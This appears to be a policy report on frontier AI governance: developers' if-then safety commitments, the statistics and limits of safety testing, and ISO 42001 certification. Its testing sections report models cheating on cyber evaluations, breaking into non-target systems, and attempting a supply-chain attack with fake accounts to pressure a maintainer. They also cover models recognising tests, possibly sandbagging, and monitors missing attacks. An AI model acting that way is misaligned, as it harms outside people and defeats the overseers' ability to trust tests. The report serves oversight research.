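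Google's case concerned when a model must be tested again. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

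This evidence does not establish a breach. A puzzle benchmark does not measure danger, some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, and Google may well have run the tests it described. But there is no agreed definition of how large a "material" change must be, and Google's two replies contained nothing outsiders could check. A rule such as "retest after any rise of ten points on these five benchmarks" would be cruder, but it would have settled whether Google owed a new evaluation.

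xAI did set a number. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's reply was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. The rule as Gallagher reports it had no exception for coding models, and a company that wants one can write it in beforehand.

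A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. Outsiders could check xAI's rule more easily than the other two because they needed only a published limit and a published score. That did not make it a good rule, because it is hard to see what tolerance for harm would justify accepting a model that lies 49 per cent of the time but not one that lies 51 per cent of the time.

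### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest record with if-then commitments. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model passed a stated capability level, the company had to introduce the next, stricter set of safeguards, and it promised to pause if it could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", a risk tolerance stated without a number.

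Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

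Anthropic's commitment changed what it built. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, although it could not show that its models had definitely passed the threshold.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision. It does not give the effect of each change, so the right-hand column below is this report's judgement.

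| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from the threshold; extends the testing interval from three months to six | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
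| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and a public roadmap | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Slightly looser |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
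| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Version 3.0 changed other commitments besides the promise to pause. Anthropic now specified safeguards for one level beyond its current models, down from two. Protecting model weights from theft by states became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories, and dropped a mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment but not made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the policy. Two months later, Anthropic restricted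 the release of Mythos because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, although no cyber threshold in its policy required this.

The additions are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with an overall judgement of the risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk rivals already create. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it describes as "not hard commitments". The existing ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place.

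A conditional form of the pause remains in an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk. The company concedes that it will often not know whether either condition holds. An auditor would struggle to find a breach, because the promise depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

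### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old promise had distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down while its competitors kept building. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

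The second reason was that some safeguards were out of reach. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for the security of model weights, and it describes the top level, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible". In Karnofsky's experience, staff worked hard towards ambitious but achievable goals, such as the classifiers, but when nobody could meet a goal, they either tried long shots or hoped the deadline would never arrive.

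Anthropic had also expected a crossed threshold to be public evidence that governments needed to act, but its announcement of version 3.0 describes a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). The company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone on such evidence would look alarmist and help its rivals.

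In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. But on balance they came to view the change more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

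Their conclusion is reasonable, but Karnofsky's first argument also supports another remedy. If the people who judge a model's capabilities face bad consequences for an unwelcome answer, the company can reduce those consequences or give the judgement to people who do not face them. Version 3.0 mostly reduced the consequences. It made outside review compulsory only when a Risk Report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and is heavily redacted.

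### A threshold that Anthropic met

Until February 2026, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. In a note on its policy page on 10 February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold and the duty attached to it.

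The remaining threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it. Gains compound, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

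Anthropic then clarified the definition twice, each time choosing the reading that is harder to meet. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not count, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count either, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a strong sign of that.

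The cut-off date for Anthropic's next Risk Report fell one week after the July revision took effect. METR, which had access to a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

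On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, because a company that no longer faced an automatic pause declared an unwelcome result based on a forecast when it could have waited for proof. A critic can answer that the declaration was easy because it required so little of the company. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical development work and researching stronger security, but does not require the company to stop anything.

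Outsiders can't check the forecast. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the frontier through legislation but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try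 a 14-day wait itself.

The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise, which Karnofsky's critics had reason to doubt. Anthropic's shares even rose by about 7 per cent that morning. But the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and only the company can judge that. An if-then commitment would have stated the conditions for resuming.

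### Numerical tolerances and false precision

A tolerance such as "acceptable levels" hides a choice about how many deaths to risk for what benefit. Stating the tolerance as a number lets people outside the company object to that choice and add up the risks across developers. If ten developers each keep to 0.0001 expected attacks a year, the public faces a total of 0.001, which may be more than it would accept. Version 3.4 instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that risk is low, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

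The argument against numerical thresholds is that nobody knows the inputs. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical targets, but they have decades of records on failed parts and accidents. AI developers have no such records for engineered pandemics or for models that sabotage their successors. Calculating these risks to two decimal places can therefore make a guess look more reliable than it is. Companies can also manipulate the result. A company whose filter stops only 99 per cent of attempts can meet the hypothetical tolerance above by assuming one attempt a year instead of ten.

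Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support it. The estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 has a similar problem, because the uncertainty in measuring AI progress is surely larger than the 0.03 gap.

Much of this objection applies to estimates, not to tolerances. An estimate can be falsely precise because it may miss the true value, whereas a tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept. A company can therefore state its tolerance exactly while admitting that its estimate of the actual risk spans a factor of 100. It could publish the whole range and build its safeguards for the pessimistic end, which in the example means stopping 99.99 per cent of attempts. Those safeguards would probably be stricter than necessary, and they would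 block some harmless users' requests.

This works best for misuse, where experts can at least argue about whether there are one or a hundred capable attempts a year. It works much less well for misaligned models, because nobody has a rate of attempts to put into the formula, and if a model can recognise tests, its results may not reflect its later behaviour. For those risks, it is probably more honest for now to give a written argument that outsiders can challenge than to give a number.

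### Learning or weakening

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy, language models were essentially chatbots. They now run code and carry out long tasks, so the policy had to change. However, a company can plausibly present almost any loosening of its policy as a lesson learned.

One of Anthropic's early changes shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has relaxed a rule for a good reason or for convenience. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had made teams rush and left them less time to improve their methods. That may be true, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a lapse that few outsiders could have found. But a company that found the rule inconvenient would also have relaxed it after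 missing the deadline.

In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed it. Outsiders can examine that argument, but the changelog doesn't record whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on the day it activated ASL-3. If it could, the change looks like a revision based on what it had learned, but if it couldn't, the company fitted the rule to its own performance, even if its argument was good.

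Besides a dated reason and an approver's name, a useful change log would record how close the company's current and planned models were to the old threshold, and whether the new one changed the outcome of any pending decision. It would also list the evidence that had appeared since the last version and anyone who objected to the change, and show the old wording next to the new. When the company loosens a rule, it could also apply the old version to every model already in training, so that no model benefits from a change made while its developers were waiting for its results.

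Anthropic already does part of this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. SB 53 is less strict, allowing 30 days after a change, but California enforces a separate, thinner compliance document, not this policy. Anthropic's (2026) list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for the small revisions since April 2026. There was none for version 3.0, the largest change, which the changelog covers in two sentences and a link.

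Anthropic's record for its roadmap is better. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps each former goal in its original wording, with the date the company set it, the target date and the outcome, so readers can compare the result with the promise. One goal from February 2026 was to find ways round the company's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it finished in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September.

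The same practice would suit the discarded AI research threshold. Anthropic could report when, if ever, one of its models became able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and whether the written case it once promised would have been ready by then.

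## How much a safety test can prove

If-then commitments depend on tests to show whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. The best result a safeguard can get is that testers attack it repeatedly and never succeed. How much that proves depends first on how many times they tried.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a safeguard fails with an unknown probability p on each attempt, and one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that it survives n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

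Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Beyond about 30 attempts, 3/n is a close approximation. The 22 per cent figure for twelve clean attempts is an upper limit. The safeguard may never fail, but twelve attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five. To show that a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, as the earlier example requires, testers would need to see it stop about 3,000 in a row. If one attack got through, they would need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

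A small sample can easily miss a serious problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If that is the true rate and the runs were independent, a tester would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong after five runs and a 6 per cent chance after 12.

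Software engineers ran into the limits of this method decades ago. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing can establish a rate that low. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when λt is about 3. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, and found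 that they still require excessive testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

Engineers can still justify some reliability claims scientifically, though Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels they can claim "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, also warned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

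Frontier developers can run thousands of short attacks on copies of a model in parallel, an advantage aircraft makers lack. This makes a 0.1 per cent bound on the failure rate practical when each attempt is a single request, but not when it is a laboratory trial with human volunteers. The bound holds only under four assumptions, all of which are doubtful for frontier models: the trials resemble real use, failures are independent, the system stays the same, and it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

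### Trials that are too easy, too alike or out of date

Before release, nobody has examples of real attacks on a new model, so developers make up their own. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes a monitor (an AI system that reviews an agent's actions) that missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. More trials would have made the lower figure more precise without correcting it.

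Standard tests also limit how much computing an agent may use on a task, a limit that would not bind a state intelligence service. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

Test failures are not independent when one fault causes many of them. After several models had reached the real internet during cyber tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. It found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake, though Claude had been told that it was not. Four in 9.2 million means little as a failure rate because only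 some of those transcripts came from the misconfigured environments. It would be more useful to measure how often the models misbehaved in those environments.

The same problem arises when testers repeat a few tasks many times. With m runs of each task and a correlation r between runs of the same task, n runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

Effective number of runs = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

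Suppose a company reports 3,000 clean runs from 60 tasks run 50 times each. If the runs are independent (r = 0), the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.6 per cent. If every run of a task ends the same way (r = 1), the company has effectively done 60 trials, and the bound is 5 per cent.

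Developers who stack safeguards also rely on them failing independently. Two monitors that each miss one attack in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. Aviation engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found this assumption problematic. Two monitors built on similar language models would probably share more blind spots than two programs written by separate teams.

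The third assumption, that the system stays the same, can fail even when its name does not change. The research organisation Epoch AI investigated why observers disagreed about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026. People who called the model overhyped had read their benchmark results correctly, but those results came from an earlier version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was much better at developing exploits. Several benchmarks also did not show this improvement, because both models were already near the maximum score.

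### Models that suspect a test

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding comes from the institute's pre-deployment tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used those tests to track the properties that allow overseers to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected in May.

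A figure like 96 per cent could greatly weaken the evidence from a safety test. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, but the model says it suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and with so few trials the upper bound on the failure rate rises from roughly 0.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If the model also suspected a test in some of those 120 trials without saying so, the useful sample would be even smaller.

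A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and Anthropic tries to measure how often it does act. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The company could at least report the rate of bad behaviour separately for transcripts scoring 6 or more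 and those scoring below 6. The comparison would be imperfect, since the scenarios that look most like tests probably differ in other ways too.

In the July incident, Mythos 5's suspicion that its targets were simulated seems to have made its behaviour worse. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies of the original environment. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a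 lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as part of a test could do so again after release.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind would not settle the question, because either cause would produce good results.

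Making tests look real is also hard. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out roughly when the institute had done some of its research.

### What each kind of test can support

A release decision may draw on tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether a safeguard works. A good result on one kind of test cannot replace another kind. A model with no harmful tendencies may still comply with a malicious user's request, and a filter on users' requests does not stop a model from causing harm unprompted.

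| Question | What a bad result supports | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Requiring the safeguards for that capability | Releasing without them, if testers used the best available tools and a large budget |
| Does it tend to do it? | Holding the model back until the developer understands why | Little by itself, if the model may have recognised the test |
| Does the safeguard hold? | Repairing it before release | Release, if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |

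Capability tests look for abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping to develop biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. A model may fail such a test despite having the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it underperformed on purpose. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) relays the institute's finding that models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, though the institute had not yet seen this happen in its own test runs.

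A success is stronger evidence, but it also needs checking, because a model that passes by cheating hasn't shown the skill being tested, although it may have shown a more worrying one. For UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, researchers used an AI monitor to search records of cyber tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not the target. One task was impossible because of a set-up mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

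Asking a model about its cheating afterwards helps little. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which is slow. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests of what a model tends to do need a realistic temptation to misbehave. In April 2026 UK AISI simulated AI companies' use of models for safety research, and looked for sabotage by pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Developers most need to know how models behave in this kind of use, but evaluation awareness also undermines these tests most, because a model can pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test.

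No settled standard defines how many trials are enough or how skilled the attackers must be. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of government institutes only in July 2026. Until standards exist, a developer that cites a test in a release decision should state the number of independent trials, the budget and the attackers' experience, so that others can judge the result.

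### How fast the evidence ages

A test result can go out of date without any change to the model. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are general-purpose prompts that get round a model's safety rules. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that passed its tests in January had been tested only against attacks that existed then. New tools and larger computing budgets can also make a model more capable than an old test result showed.

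Results from one model are also a poor guide to the next. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and recent models exceeded the institute's earlier trends. Behaviour is even harder to predict because it does not consistently improve or worsen with each new model. In September 2026, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models, while Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5. The cheating study found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and its researchers think training methods matter a great deal.

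The world around a model changes too. In the institute's July 2026 comparison, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer might justify strict safeguards by saying they give defenders time to prepare, but that argument is weaker now than a year earlier.

An expiry date on test records, such as the 90 days in the hypothetical release gate, helps with gradual change but not with a new jailbreak published on the second day. The company's list of changes that trigger a retest should therefore include outside events, such as a new attack technique or cheaper computing for attackers. Auditors have a related problem when deciding how often to return.

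### Testing before the public release is too late

Frontier companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. If testing had begun only a week before the announcement, the model would have been available internally for at least five weeks without being tested.

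*Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of Mythos Preview's safety documentation, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before staff could use the model in agentic tools. In a day, testers can run thousands of short trials, which could reveal a model that misbehaves often, but they can't observe work that takes an agent several days or read many of the transcripts.

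In October 2024, UK AISI was already describing tests at intervals across a system's whole life cycle, for example whenever a model in training surpassed the previous state of the art, as more sophisticated than testing before deployment. Two years later, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It sets out the new technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgently needed, based on three years of testing frontier models.

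The institute wants to develop these practices with companies and other technical authorities rather than impose them, and they could later inform formal standards. Engineers can revise a voluntary practice far sooner than a legislature can amend a law, but the companies with the weakest practices can ignore it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was less patient in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), which listed ten gaps in the governance of AI, including controls on internal deployment and training, enforceable containment, and safety evidence before release.

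After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and improved its own controls. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming most of its work in the autumn: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring of test runs, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. An outsider could check the first two without knowing anything about how the models work.

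### Gross failures and checkable controls

The usual reply to these doubts is that an imperfect test can still catch a gross failure. A safeguard that fails half the time has one chance in 4,096 of withstanding all 12 independent attempts, so even a small test will almost certainly expose it. Most of the problems above also weaken clean results far more than bad ones. The July exercise was small and had badly designed internet access, yet it revealed a serious problem with Mythos 5.

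Anthropic made a version of this argument about deception in April 2026, when it judged that Mythos Preview's ability to deceive did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". The argument is convincing as long as models are poor at either recognising tests or hiding what they can do, but they may improve at both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A sudden change is the most serious of these problems for the argument, because developers could not predict it from the previous year's success at catching gross failures.

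The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* sensibly concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the centre of a developer's efforts to keep control. It recommends relying more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

Auditors can verify several controls without solving the problem of model evaluation, because these controls are ordinary software and office procedures. To check access rights, an auditor can list every person and program able to copy the weights or reach the internet, compare the list with the approved one, and then try a forbidden connection. To check approvals, the auditor only needs to compare dates and signatures, as described for the release gate. To test logging, the auditor can carry out a harmless, marked action and check that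 it appears in the log within minutes. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists least privilege (granting an agent only the access that its task needs), traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles in its guidance on AI agents.

Such checks take little effort compared with what they can prevent. In Anthropic's four incidents, the environments were supposed to have no internet access. Trying to open a public web page from inside one of them would have revealed the mistake in seconds, before a model was involved.

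These controls limit the damage a model can do, whatever its intentions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". But how well the controls work still depends partly on the model's abilities. A sandbox that resists human testers may not resist a model that is better at finding software flaws, so a developer needs to retest the sandbox with each stronger model. AI monitors depend on evaluation even more. An auditor can verify from the logs that a monitor ran during every session and that someone answered its alerts, but not how many attacks it missed.

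## Management-system standards and certification

A release gate or sandbox that works today can stop working within a year because its owner leaves, a new kind of model arrives, or a manager switches it off to meet a deadline. A management system is meant to catch such lapses. It is an organisation's documented cycle of setting objectives, carrying them out, checking the results and correcting failures. An outside body can examine the cycle and certify that it meets a published standard. Other industries have used this kind of certification for decades, so there is evidence on how useful it is.

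### Plan, do, check, act

Quality engineers call the cycle plan-do-check-act. To plan, the hypothetical company with the release gate might set an objective, such as running no unapproved models, and assign people and money to it. Running the gate is the "do" step. To check, someone lists the models that ran on the company's machines last quarter and finds two without an approval. To act, the company stops both, finds out how they got past the gate and closes that route. It uses what it learned in the next plan.

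Until 2012, the management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each had their own layout. Most now share a ten-clause structure. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clauses 4 to 7 roughly correspond to planning, 8 to doing, 9 to checking and 10 to acting. A company that already runs a certified information security system can therefore reuse much of its document control and audit programme when it adopts the AI standard, ISO 42001. Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* notes that this standard has an annex on combining it with the standards for quality and information security.

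### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, appeared in December 2023 and is still in its first edition. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, so a bakery that uses a chatbot could seek the same certificate as a frontier developer. The table shows what each clause would mean for the company with the gate.

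| Clause | What the organisation must do | At the company with the release gate |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify the issues and people that affect its AI aims, and define the scope of the system | Includes research clusters in the scope, as well as customer products |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and decide who has what authority | Lets the head of safety block a launch |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, plan impact assessments, set objectives | Decides that safeguards must stop 99 per cent of test attacks |
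| 7. Support | Provide resources, skills and controlled documents | Trains a deputy who can approve requests at night |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes | Runs the gate, and reassesses a model that gets new tools |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit internally, and have top management review the system | Compares the models running with the approvals |
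| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Finds out why two models had no approval |

Few requirements in management-system standards are controls in themselves. Saxton (2026) compared the 65 items in ISO/IEC 42001 with a separate catalogue of AI controls, which met 48 of them directly and 17 in part. One item that was hard to match was the duty to run the management system as a whole, which no single control can satisfy.

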